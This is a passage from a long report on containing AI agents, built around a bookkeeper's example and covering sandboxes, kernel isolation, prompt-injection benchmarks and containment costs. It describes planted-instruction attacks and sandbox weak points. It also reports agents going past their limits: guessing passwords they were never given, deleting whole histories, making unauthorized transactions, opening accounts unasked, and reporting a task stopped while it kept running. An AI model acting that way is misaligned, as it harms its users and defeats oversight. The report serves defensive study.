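| Removes only harmless requests | 43.2 | 5.5 | 40.0 |
| Also contains 84% of the harmful ones | 6.9 | 0.9 | 6.4 |
| Runs 84% of the harmful ones without containing them | 48.9 | 42.9 | 48.4 |

Removing harmless prompts doesn't reduce the damage unless the user reads the remaining ones more carefully. If her miss rate fell to 55%, as with the plainest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the number she misses would fall from 43 to about 28. A sandbox helps far more when it keeps harmful actions from doing damage. A sandbox with the wrong settings is worse than none, because commands that someone would have reviewed now run unseen.

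The bookkeeper's agent asks for approval once a month, so fatigue hardly affects her, but she could still overlook the stranger's address. Even with the two most informative approval screens, volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 17 of 80 requests in which the problem was visible in the action itself. She already knows the only correct recipient, so a fixed rule that allows only that address is safer than asking her. She should still decide herself whether the agent may reopen a closed month.

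### A study that could settle it

No published experiment compares the three authorizers on people's own work over a long period. Anthropic found that 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user hadn't requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But it examined only sessions its safety systems had already flagged, and users had chosen their own mode.

A better study would randomly assign people to approve actions themselves, use a model reviewer or write a policy, with or without a sandbox. Participants would use the agent for their normal work for three months. Before each task, they would privately record what the agent was allowed to do, so that researchers could judge its actions against the participant's intent. The agent program would occasionally insert a harmful request and intercept it after the decision, before it could run. *AI Agents Push Humans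 Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting such known errors to measure oversight.

If one request in 1,000 were planted and each person saw 200 requests a day, each person would face about twelve planted requests in three months, and a group of a hundred people would make about 1,200 decisions on them. Randomly varying the number of harmless prompts would also show how fatigue grows with the number of prompts, which Turan's simulation did not measure. For local agents, the study would need a reviewer small enough to run beside the main model on a laptop.

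## How well the boundaries hold

A working sandbox can still limit the damage if the bookkeeper or a reviewing model approves the wrong command. If she sets a rule barring the agent from her tax folder and it opens a tax return anyway, there are three possible explanations, and each needs a different repair.

| Kind of failure | How the agent reached the tax return | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the boundary | A kernel bug let a command past the rule | The kernel's developers fix the bug, and she installs the update |
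| A gap in coverage | The rule applied to shell commands, but the agent used a file tool that runs outside the sandbox | The agent's developer applies the same rule to the file tool |
| Too wide a setting | She had granted access to the whole Documents folder | She grants access to the Invoices folder only |

Moving the agent's commands into a virtual machine would protect her from most kernel bugs. It would close the gap only if she moved the file tool too, and it wouldn't help if she shared the whole Documents folder with the virtual machine.

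### The dispute over the shared kernel

In a process sandbox or a container, the agent's commands use the same kernel as the rest of the computer. Defenders of process sandboxes think this isolation is strong enough for daily work because system makers patch their kernels regularly and a filter can block many of the calls that a command might abuse. They also point out that the agent can use the person's real files and programs. Defenders of virtual machines expect capable models to find flaws in the kernel, perhaps faster than people install the patches.

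Docker, whose containers share the host's kernel, now argues that agents need stronger isolation. In its view, a shared kernel was fine as long as developers knew what was inside a container and mainly feared bugs in their own software, but an agent can do things they didn't expect. Sekaran and Selajev explain in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers* that Docker Sandboxes therefore run each agent in a micro-VM with its own kernel and private copy of Docker's container software. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument, but Microsoft, which supports both approaches, also cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

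Sandboxes differ in how much they reveal about the host. Vaughan (2026) reports that programs in two micro-VM products, E2B and microsandbox, could see no details that identified the host. Programs in gVisor could see two. Programs in Daytona, which uses containers, could see ten, including the kernel version and the disks' serial numbers. Knowing the kernel version helps an attacker narrow down which known flaws the host might still have.

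The same comparison counted system calls, but those figures are harder to interpret. Ordinary containers exposed 57 to 62 calls to the host's kernel even with a filter. gVisor's filter allows 84, but gVisor handles most of a program's calls itself instead of passing them to the host. Microsandbox has no such filter and relies on its virtual machine. An attacker needs only one flawed call, and these counts don't measure how many calls are flawed.

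Virtual machines can fail too. NHIMG's *Sandbox selection for AI coding agents is a threat model decision* summarizes a review in which the company Pillar Security examined 14 sandboxes and found a way for every type to fail. A kernel flaw can break a container, and gVisor depends on its own code being correct. Pillar Security's *Your AI agent will run untrusted code now what* still rates micro-VMs as the strongest type, though more complicated to operate.

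A small local model is unlikely to discover a kernel flaw by itself, but the person who wrote the white text could find one beforehand, perhaps with a much stronger model, and the local model would then only have to run a file. The bookkeeper's risk therefore depends more on how quickly she installs updates and whether the agent ever runs programs from strangers than on how capable her model is. An agent that only extracts text from PDFs gives an attacker fewer opportunities than a coding agent that regularly downloads packages, although a bug in the PDF software could provide one.

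### Protections missing inside the agent

The kernel dispute is about the boundary around an agent, while *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the protections inside it. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs, while ordinary programs run at ring 3. The title is an analogy, since a coding agent is an ordinary program and the kernel still checks its requests. Li and colleagues mean that the agent has no less privileged level of its own for untrusted material. The model's output runs with all the user's authority, whether the model is following the user or a sentence in a downloaded file.

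One study took 116 mechanisms, such as memory limits, file locks and audit logs, from standard operating system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. It used the documentation and available source code of five agents, and the research literature.

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | 11 | The mechanism works much as it does in an operating system |
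| Weakened | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids |
| Missing | 65 | The researchers found no counterpart |
| Changed | 14 | The mechanism works so differently that the usual defences don't carry over |

Li and colleagues consider the weakened mechanisms the most dangerous, because the user believes a protection is in place. Only four of the eleven equivalent mechanisms are protections, and all four, including sandboxing, sit at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

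Documentation often doesn't make clear whether a limit is enforced by code or is only an instruction in the prompt. The researchers therefore ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. The results matched the verdicts for sixteen mechanisms, made them more precise for seven, and changed them from missing to weakened for two.

| Protection | Result | What the protection depended on |
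|---|---|---|
| Keeping file changes in the permitted folder | The file tool refused a write, but the same write succeeded through the shell | The model not trying the shell |
| Keeping the agent away from internal network addresses | The shell could reach them | The model not trying |
| Ignoring a false date in a note | The date changed no decision in 30 runs | The model checking the computer's clock |
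| Ignoring a false time from a tool | The agents accepted it in all 15 runs | Nothing |
| Recognising who sent a message | In Codex, a forged sender line looked the same as a real one; the other two altered such lines in code | In Codex, the model's judgement |
| Restoring only what the user really said | All three accepted a forged entry in a saved conversation as the user's words | Nothing |
| Stopping a task | An agent could report that a task had stopped while its program kept running | Nothing |

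This kind of protection can look sound in tests. The agents passed 30 date tests in a row because the model happened to check the clock, but no code required it to. When a tool supplied the false time, the agents didn't compare it with a second source.

Li and colleagues judge which defences a user can rely on by applying an old test for a reference monitor, the part of a system that checks every access. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and simple enough for people to verify. Rules in the prompt fail all three requirements. A sandbox enforced by the operating system passes, but for verification the researchers require only that someone can check the policy in advance, not that the kernel enforcing it has been proven free of flaws. Such a proof exists for seL4, a small specialised kernel, but not for the kernels of Windows, macOS or Linux, so passing the test doesn't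 settle the dispute about shared kernels.

A sandbox around the whole agent program would close the gap in the file rules, because the same limit would then apply to the file tool and the shell. It wouldn't protect the agent's records. Li and colleagues found that agents load their notes as instructions in later sessions. If the bookkeeper's agent copied the white text into its notes in October, it could load that text as an instruction in November, even without the bad invoice. She can prevent this by deleting the agent's notes and saved conversations after each run. She loses little by doing so, because each month's task is the same.

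The evidence for the study's 116 verdicts is limited. For 84 of them, it is the researchers' own reading of how agents are designed. The experiments used one model and particular versions of the three programs, with no person at the keyboard. They tested whether a limit exists but did not measure how often an attack gets past it. The study also leaves out agents that work through a browser or the screen.

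### What Microsoft promises for MXC

MXC, Microsoft's common layer over the sandboxes of Windows, macOS and Linux, became generally available four months after a public warning about its security. In the June documentation, copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, Microsoft wrote that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently" and that the developer kit sometimes generated policies that allowed too much. In August, Microsoft still listed denied paths as unsupported on Windows and the proxy as unsupported on macOS.

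Microsoft removed the warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. No backend changed at the same time, so the removal reflects Microsoft's greater confidence rather than new protection. *Microsoft Execution Containers* says that containment "is designed to prevent" an action outside the policy, whatever the model or its code attempts. This describes the purpose of containment, and each backend's documentation gives a better idea of what a user can expect.

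| Backend | What the October documentation promises | What is still lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Process container on Windows | It enforces denied paths | A separate kernel |
| Bubblewrap on Linux | Outgoing traffic can leave only through the proxy | A separate kernel |
| Seatbelt on macOS | Outgoing traffic can leave only through the proxy | A separate kernel, and its own rules for hosts, addresses and ports |
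| NanVix and Hyperlight micro-VMs | Each has its own kernel | Stable status, as both remain experimental |

Some of the promised changes close gaps in the preview, where a program on Linux or macOS could ignore the proxy and connect directly. Now a program that ignores the proxy gets no connection. On macOS, MXC rejects a policy that lists permitted hosts, and Microsoft tells developers to put the list in the proxy. Rejecting the policy is safer than accepting it and ignoring the list, which would leave the developer believing in a limit that doesn't exist. Willison pointed out that Anthropic's sandbox package supports such lists using the same macOS features, so the limitation comes partly from MXC's design.

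Two Windows computers can also enforce the same policy through different mechanisms. Holmwood found that the process container in the June code used the strongest method the computer supported, out of three. The newest versions of Windows could set up the sandbox themselves. On other computers, MXC temporarily changed the permission lists of the user's own files and kept a record so that it could restore them even after a crash. The October documentation still describes such temporary changes on computers without the newer method.

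Microsoft's code included a test program that runs inside a container and confirms that forbidden actions, such as reading the clipboard, fail. This helps detect mistakes in setting up the limits, but it doesn't test whether a determined attacker could break out. GitHub, whose coding agent uses MXC, still describes its local sandbox as a lighter form of isolation without a virtual machine. For the bookkeeper, the process container is a reasonable guard against a faulty command or a planted instruction, but she has less reason to trust it with a program written by a skilled attacker.

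### Comparing four products

In November, the security company Kudelski compared nono, Docker Sandboxes, microsandbox and OpenShell in *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026). The comparison covers products on both sides of the kernel dispute, but they also differ in other ways.

| Product | Boundary | Feature that affects how well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| nono | Kernel rules on the agent's process | The rules last as long as the process does |
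| Docker Sandboxes | A micro-VM for each agent | The agent gets its own container software, separate from the user's |
| microsandbox | A micro-VM for each sandbox | The sandbox can hold placeholders instead of real passwords and keys |
| OpenShell | Rules for files, processes and network connections | File and process rules are fixed at the start, but network rules can change during a run |

Nono supports Windows only through WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows, according to Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026). The bookkeeper could use Nono for the commands that read her invoices, but it wouldn't confine an old Windows accounting program.

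OpenShell's network rules can be narrower than a list of hosts. In an example from *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (Vaughan, 2026), one named program may send only read requests to GitHub, and no other program may connect to anything. This makes it much harder to upload stolen files through an approved host, although a read request can still carry a little data. The rules can be changed during a run, which is convenient when an agent turns out to need another host, but the agent must not be able to run the command that changes them.

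In *AI Insight #5*, from September, the German consultancy TNG Technology Consulting describes six attacks it tried on each of four sandboxes: Claude Code's sandbox, nono, a container and a safety wrapper called OMAC. For the test, it set up a fake app with a settings file full of access keys. No sandbox blocked all six attacks, but each did better than having none. TNG built the container setup and OMAC itself, and six attacks are too few to rank the products.

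As in the fake app, developers often keep keys in the same folder as the code, so a sandbox that gives the agent the folder also gives it the keys. A separate kernel doesn't prevent this. Help Net Security writes that an agent with too many permissions inside a container or micro-VM "still holds every key it was handed". Nono has a newer feature that gives each tool call only the authority it needs, so a tool that reads invoices wouldn't receive the mail password.

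### When the agent has more access than it needs

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves the internet connection on so that the agent can look up missing supplier details. One supplier's website shows these details only to registered customers, so the agent opens an account in the firm's name instead of stopping. The bookkeeper didn't want that, but no boundary has failed, because she allowed the agent to use the internet.

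A virtual machine with the same connection would also let the registration through. She needs a narrower setting. She can turn the connection off and look up the few missing details herself.

A policy drafted from a recorded run can also allow too much. MXC's audit mode, which drafts such policies, turns the sandbox off while it records, and Microsoft warns developers never to use it on code they don't trust. An agent that reads invoices from strangers shouldn't be recorded this way, even if the agent program itself is trustworthy.

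### Which kind of failure is most common

Gaps in coverage are the problem found most often. In the map by Li and colleagues, 91 of the 116 mechanisms are missing or weakened, and the experiments repeatedly found that one route was limited while another was not. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside its command sandbox, and MXC's preview let programs on two systems bypass the proxy. In each case, an action could go ahead even if the part meant to block it worked perfectly.

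Overly broad settings probably rank second among the reasons boundaries fail. They may rank first in daily use, where nobody has counted them properly. One sign that they are common there is that many Claude Code users write broad approval rules.

Flaws in kernels and hypervisors appear least often here, but that is weak evidence that they are rare. Li and colleagues didn't attack the kernel, and their method couldn't have revealed a flaw in it. Users who rely on the agent program's own checks as the boundary have more reason to worry about flaws, because the audit of OpenClaw found hundreds in one such program. Better models will probably make both kinds of flaw easier to find, for the developers who repair them as well as for attackers.

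For now, the bookkeeper gains more from checking how the agent could reach her tax folder than from replacing a process sandbox with a virtual machine. She can put a harmless file in the folder and have the agent try to open it, once with a shell command and once with its file tool. If the agent uses the screen, she should also have it try the accounting program's "Open" dialog. The test shows that the boundary holds only if the agent tries to open the file and the operating system refuses. If the model declines to try, the boundary remains untested, and instructions in next month's invoice might lead the model to try.

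## What a sandbox can do once the agent works with real accounts and apps

Keeping the agent out of the tax folder doesn't protect the bookkeeper's accounts. Her mail is on a server, and her payments go through the accounting program. If she signs the agent in to both, the white text can make it send the invoices to the stranger. The agent needs only the permissions she gave it to read the invoice folder, click in the mail program and send messages.

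Critics of sandboxes argue that isolating the laptop protects the wrong things once an agent works in signed-in apps. Defenders reply that a sandbox still limits what else a misled agent can reach. The importance of this limit depends partly on how often current models follow instructions planted in the text they read.

### How planted text gets onto the screen

An agent that works from screenshots passes the model everything in the picture, whoever wrote it.

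| Where the text is | How a stranger gets it there | Why it is hard to catch |
|---|---|---|
| A document | Adds small grey print to an invoice | The bookkeeper sees an ordinary bill |
| A web page | Buys an advertisement on a site the agent visits | The page can change between visits |
| A notification | Sends her a chat message while the agent works | It appears without anyone opening it |
| A picture of text | Sends a scanned invoice | A filter that searches only extracted text finds nothing |
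| The label of a control | Writes a hidden description for a button on a web page | It is in the accessibility tree but not on the screen |

Notifications mainly affect agents that use the screen. A chat message that arrives during the task can appear in the agent's next screenshot, whereas a file-reading tool returns only the file the agent requested. The message wouldn't appear on a separate desktop with no chat or mail program.

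Planted content can mislead an agent without containing an instruction. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement, and it worked because it looked like something the agent already planned to click.

### What the kernel checks when the agent clicks "Send"

Suppose the agent has opened a message in the bookkeeper's mail program, attached the forty invoices and typed the stranger's address. Sending the message takes four more steps:

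1. The model outputs a click at the position of the "Send" button.
2. The agent program asks the operating system to produce the click, which it has permission to do.
3. The mail program receives the click and reads the attached files, which the bookkeeper's account may open.
4. The mail program connects to the firm's mail server, which accepts her login and delivers the message.

Every check would give the same result if she were sending the summary to the owner herself. The same is true inside a virtual machine.

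### Attacks on agents that use the screen

Several tests from 2025 measure such attacks. According to *MirrorGuard* (2026), OS-Harm covers harmful user requests, prompt injection, and misbehaviour by the model itself. RedTeamCUA plants instructions for agents that operate a whole desktop, and VPI-Bench puts them in the visible content of web pages. The tests' original results are for models that developers have since replaced.

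*SIR* (2026) used RedTeamCUA to show why testing against a fixed list of attacks is inadequate. Its software analyzes failed attacks, derives general lessons from them and writes new attacks. These succeeded more often than RedTeamCUA's own against three screen-using agents. A model that resists every published attack may therefore still obey a new one developed from failed attempts.

Anthropic reports results against Shade, an adaptive automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. Shade optimized its attacks directly against 14 screen-use scenarios and made 200 attempts at each. The older figures below, for Claude Opus 4.6, come from VentureBeat's account of the February system card.

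| Model, with extended reasoning | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts | The same, with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

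For the newer models, the safeguards are filters that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, but they made little difference here. Most of the improvement since February comes from the models themselves, although the attacks may also have changed between the two reports.

To see what these rates could mean for the bookkeeper, suppose the same supplier sends her a bad invoice every month. If each has an average chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one works within a year is at most:

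```
1 − (1 − p)^12

p = 17.8%    about 90%
p = 0.07%    about 0.8%
```

This is an upper limit because in some situations every attempt fails, so retrying helps the attacker less than the formula assumes. A supplier who has never seen her setup would also probably do worse than Shade, which was trained on the test scenarios.

Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from public competitions, covering coding, other tools and screen use. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports success rates of 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against the older GPT-5.6 Sol on a nearly identical set. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often in screen use, at 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools.

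Older models did much worse on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers with ten attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases. But results also depend on the attacks used. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, while the 4.8% in the September card comes from a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

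### Tests where current models still fail

Gray Swan has built a stronger version of Shade for coding tasks by training it for longer on more varied attacks. It raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 2.7% to 90.9%, and filters brought that down to 18.2%. An older Claude model, which takes over when a safety filter flags a request, answered some of them, but attacks also succeeded against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic considers this test far more favourable to attackers than real conditions, because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is scored on. Anthropic reports no test of screen use against an equally strong attacker, so the 0.07% might not hold against one.

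GPT-6 Astra's results vary even more. In OpenAI's own tests, it resisted 99.79% of indirect injections (instructions hidden in outside content). *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested GPT-6 models, including Astra at three levels of reasoning effort, as coding agents that controlled robot arms. Instructions planted in emails, vendor updates and driver messages succeeded 82% to 91% of the time, and no model refused a task or asked for confirmation. These percentages could come from as few as eleven injection cases per setting, and controlling a robot arm is different from office work. But an old accounting program is also an unusual setting, and resistance learned elsewhere may not carry over to it.

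*INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks on 19 models of different ages compromised 19.6% of runs when a model judged the results, and 15.4% when fixed checks were used. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office work from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

These results show how models, filters and attackers affect success rates, but none compares the same attack with and without a sandbox. The tests ran in artificial environments, with no real accounts at risk, and an attack counted as a success when it reached its goal there. The success rates therefore measure how often a misled agent takes the harmful step, while the amount of damage depends on the accounts and apps its user has connected.

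### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also misuse a signed-in app when nobody has planted anything to mislead it. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) made 45 riskier versions of 40 desktop tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete. The instructions stayed the same, but each version contained something the agent should leave alone. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds history from other sites. The agent can delete only the YouTube entries or take the shortcut of deleting the entire history.

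Claude completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely. In the other 17 (37.8%), it reached the user's goal but broke a safety condition, most often in tasks where it could delete or overwrite something. Adding a second model to review each action reduced the unsafe completions to 15 and left the safe ones at 28. The reviewer stopped one safe run and one unsafe run. In a separate test of single actions, none of the four reviewers correctly judged more than 57% of the actions from these riskier tasks.

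The tasks come from OSWorld, which runs them in virtual machines. If an agent mistakenly deletes the browser history in a virtual machine, the researchers' own computers are unaffected, but the history in that machine is still lost.

OpenAI tested for unintended actions in realistic email, messaging, browsing and sales apps. The tasks included ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

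| Unwanted result | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy greatly reduced the older model's unauthorized transactions. It didn't reduce Astra's leaks of private data, perhaps because a model requests confirmation only for actions it identifies as risky. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

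Agents may also try to log in with passwords they weren't given. Anthropic gave its models screen tasks that began at a login page, without giving them a password. In every run, all the Claude models it tested tried to guess or otherwise obtain one. Anthropic traced this behavior to training tasks that accidentally rewarded guessing, and it has removed those tasks from future training. If the bookkeeper gives her agent a restricted login for the accounting program, she should make sure the administrator's password isn't easy to guess, like "admin123". A sandbox can help directly here by keeping a text file of passwords out of the agent's reach.

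### Do small local models resist less well?

The models with the lowest rates in these tests run on remote servers. There is less evidence on models that fit on a laptop, and it is much less encouraging.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested three small open-weight models as agents that manage computer networks. Under attack and without defences, Qwen2.5-7B took an unsafe action in 96.25% of cases and Mistral-7B in 92.5%. Safety instructions in the prompt helped Llama3.1-8B much more than Qwen, so instructions that work for one model may do little for another. All three models are from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks didn't use a desktop.

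The same study compared defences and found that 37.8% of strong attacks still led to unsafe actions when safety instructions were the only defence. A list that permanently blocked the most dangerous tool reduced this to 5%. The researchers saw no unsafe actions when a program required separate authorization for risky actions, because the attacks couldn't supply that authorization. A control outside the model may therefore protect someone with a weak model more than a better prompt would.

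*I-HITL* (2026) compared ten models using attacks meant to remove a spending limit, steal login details or take over an account. The open Qwen and DeepSeek models were much more vulnerable than the closed ones, and no attack succeeded against Claude. But open models aren't necessarily small, and many Qwen and DeepSeek models are too large for a laptop. The weaker GPT and Gemini models also did badly, which suggests that ability and recent training matter more than whether the weights are public.

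Some open models followed the attacker's instructions but failed to finish the account takeover, which took more steps than the other attacks. A small model can therefore appear resistant because it can't complete the attack. If the bookkeeper replaces it with a more capable model that follows planted instructions just as often, more attacks may succeed.

There is still no comparison for desktop work that tests current laptop-sized models and the best remote models on the same screen tasks, with attacks tuned separately to each. Anthropic's comparison on the Gray Swan benchmark left the open model Qwen 3.8 out of the screen tasks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains another difficulty. Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions on a different model and inserted an attack partway through, but the attacks came from Shade, which had trained against Claude models. They might work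 less well on another model, making that model look safer than it is.

Public weights also help the attacker. Someone who knows or guesses which model the bookkeeper uses can download it and test thousands of versions of an invoice on it without anyone noticing. Until better tests exist, she should assume that her local model will follow a well-written planted instruction, and set its access accordingly.

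### Private data, untrusted text and a way to send

In 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, whoever writes the untrusted content may be able to steal the private data. Removing any one of them blocks the theft, even if the model obeys every planted instruction.

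Meta's "Rule of Two", from the same year, is similar but broader. During one session, an agent should have no more than two of these: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, for example by approving its actions.

The bookkeeper's invoices are both private data and untrusted content, so she can't remove either without removing the task. The easiest part to take away is the means of sending. The four approaches to containment affect the combination differently:

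| Approach | Private data | Untrusted content | Way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking permission | Unchanged | Unchanged | Remains, but she must approve each message |
| Restricting commands | Only the Invoices folder | Unchanged | Gone if the mail server is off the list |
| Separate desktop | Only what she connects | The invoices, but not her notifications | Gone if she leaves out mail and blocks the network |
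| Narrow operations | Only what the operations return | With a design like CaMeL, the planning model never reads it | Only a message to the owner |

Some of the ways an agent can send data out are easy to overlook. Many accounting programs have a button that emails a document to a customer or supplier. If the program sends the email through its own server, blocking the mail program won't stop it. Files can also leave through a folder that syncs with other people's computers, and text from an invoice can leave in a web search.

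Splitting the task between two agents can help, but the text they exchange is still untrusted. If an offline agent reads the invoices and passes a summary to another agent that can use the bookkeeper's mail, the planted sentence could end up in the summary and mislead the second agent. A broker that can email only the owner avoids this problem because it doesn't interpret the text.

The lethal trifecta describes theft of data, but an attacker can also profit from a change to the accounts. An invoice might contain hidden instructions to replace the supplier's bank details with the attacker's. If the agent obeys, the firm's next payment to that supplier goes to the attacker, even though the agent sent nothing out. Meta's rule covers this case, because the agent reads untrusted invoices, has access to the accounts and can change them. Even on a desktop with no network, someone has to check any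 new bank details before the firm pays.

### Microsoft's warning and the argument for containment

In its description of the Windows agent workspace, Microsoft warns of prompt injection, in which malicious content in documents or parts of the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware. The company advises that only people who understand the security risks turn the feature on, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Highlights Security Risks Introduced by New Agentic AI Feature*.

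The same document sets out Microsoft's principle that an agent's "actions must be able to be contained". *Is Claude Safe?* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Anthropic similarly recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges when Claude controls the screen, because Claude may follow instructions in web pages or images.

A sandbox works much better against malware than against theft, Microsoft's two examples. Deleting a virtual machine removes the malware inside it but doesn't undo the theft of invoices.

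The strongest argument for containment is that it stops one bad invoice from endangering everything else she has. The possible damage depends on her setup:

| What the agent can use | What one bad invoice could cost her |
|---|---|
| Her own desktop, with everything signed in | Her invoices, tax returns, bank access and mail |
| A separate desktop with the accounting program and her mail account | Her invoices, her mail and any account whose password she can reset by email |
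| The same desktop with a new mail account that only sends | The invoices, and wrong or unauthorized entries in the accounts |
| No mail or other network access, a copy of the accounts and a login that can't approve payments | Wrong entries, which she can find and correct before using the copy |

Connecting the user's usual mail account weakens the separate desktop more than any other connection, because an agent that can read the inbox can also confirm requests that services verify by email, such as a request for a higher spending limit. The payments company Circle added a warning against giving agents access to email after it received a report of the attack on spending limits described in *I-HITL*.

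As the critics say, a sandbox can't make a connected account safe. But the possible damage differs between the setups in the table by far more than one stolen message, and the bookkeeper can choose among them without knowing how often her model follows planted instructions. For the accounts she does connect, she needs limits enforced by the service itself. Her bank, for example, can require the owner to approve every new payee by phone, using a device the agent can't access. The agent on her laptop then can't give that approval, even if an invoice completely misleads it.

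## What containment costs in speed and usefulness

Every limit on the bookkeeper's agent takes away something it could have used. Critics of strict containment say that it removes the access that made the agent worth having. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in *How we contain Claude across products* that coding agents are of limited use without the user's files, shell and network. Defenders reply that a firm boundary lets people leave the agent alone for longer. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended without asking about each action.

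Measurements mostly support the view that sandboxing adds little delay, but critics have a better case that it makes models less useful for tasks that need administrator rights, new software or a connection to someone else's server.

### The delay for each command

Unsloth, a program for running models on one's own computer, has a sandbox that adds 50 ms to each tool call with bubblewrap on Linux, 110 ms with Seatbelt on macOS and 164 ms with MXC on Windows, according to its published figures. Its weaker mode takes only 3 to 10 ms because it just searches the command's text for forbidden names, such as the commands that delete or download files. Zed explains that such a search can't replace a sandbox because an agent can put the forbidden command in a script or have Python run it.

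Whether 164 ms matters depends on how long the model takes between commands. Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentStop*, recorded a coding agent on an Apple M1 Max laptop with a local model of 30 billion parameters. One task took about 600 seconds and a little over 30 rounds of model output and tool calls, or roughly 20 seconds a round. A task of 300 calls would give the bookkeeper's agent seven for each invoice, with a few to spare:

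```
model and tools   300 × 20 s    = 6,000 s (100 minutes)
Linux sandbox     300 × 0.050 s = 15 s
macOS sandbox     300 × 0.110 s = 33 s
Windows sandbox   300 × 0.164 s = 49 s
```

The sandbox adds less than 1% in each case. The figures come from different computers, and Unsloth doesn't name its hardware, but even a sandbox ten times slower than the Windows one would add only about eight minutes.

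The delay matters more with a fast remote model. If each round took two seconds, the same task would take ten minutes, and the Windows sandbox would add 8% to that time.

### Start-up time and memory

Sandboxes with stronger boundaries usually take longer to start. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compare their Linux process sandbox with several others. In their test on a computer with an AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor and 8 GB of memory, Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock to run a trivial command. They give approximate start-up times for the rest. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports that full virtual machines often take tens of seconds to start, so the last row assumes 20 seconds.

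| Boundary | Start-up | Total if each of 300 commands starts a new one |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | 2 s |
| Bubblewrap | 30 ms | 9 s |
| Firecracker micro-VM | 100 ms | 30 s |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 1 minute |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms | 1.5 minutes |
| Full virtual machine | 20 s | 100 minutes |

Starting a virtual machine for every command would double the 100-minute task, while starting one and keeping it open would add 20 seconds. Keeping a container open does create some extra work. In *OS-Level Sandboxing*, Enyioha decided against it for a coding agent because of abandoned containers, stale folder mounts and port conflicts.

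Some sandboxes also slow programs down after they start. In Wang and Zheng's test, the database Redis handled about 76% as many requests in Docker as it did without a sandbox, while Sandlock made no measurable difference. According to Enyioha, gVisor adds 10% to 50% overhead to commands that make many system calls, such as searching a large codebase.

On a laptop that also runs the model, memory may be a bigger problem than time. The containers in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) used about 50 MB when idle and 200 MB at their peak, on a server with 2 TB of memory. TClone's sixteen desktop copies averaged a little over half a gigabyte each. A virtual machine for the bookkeeper's accounting program needs far more, since Microsoft's minimum for Windows 11 is 4 GB. Pham and colleagues write that a compressed 30-billion-parameter model can run on a device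 with 24 GB. A 4 GB virtual machine would take a sixth of that memory.

The sandbox also keeps its memory while the agent waits for the model. In *TideSand*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found this on servers, where the sandbox's processors were mostly idle during the wait. On a laptop, the local model runs during this wait and may need the memory. TideSand moves a waiting sandbox's memory to disk and restores it before the next command. A laptop could use the same method, although the researchers built it for machines that run many agents.

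They also found that commands ran more slowly and less predictably when the sandbox had fewer processors and less memory. An agent trying to speed up a program may wrongly attribute this slowness to the program instead of the shortage of resources.

### Ordinary tasks that fail

A sandbox with no network can't download software, and an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has started. In the sessions that *Readie* (2026) examined, 30.8% of agents used new software packages after their first turn. Preinstalling a fixed set of packages would therefore still leave many agents without some they need.

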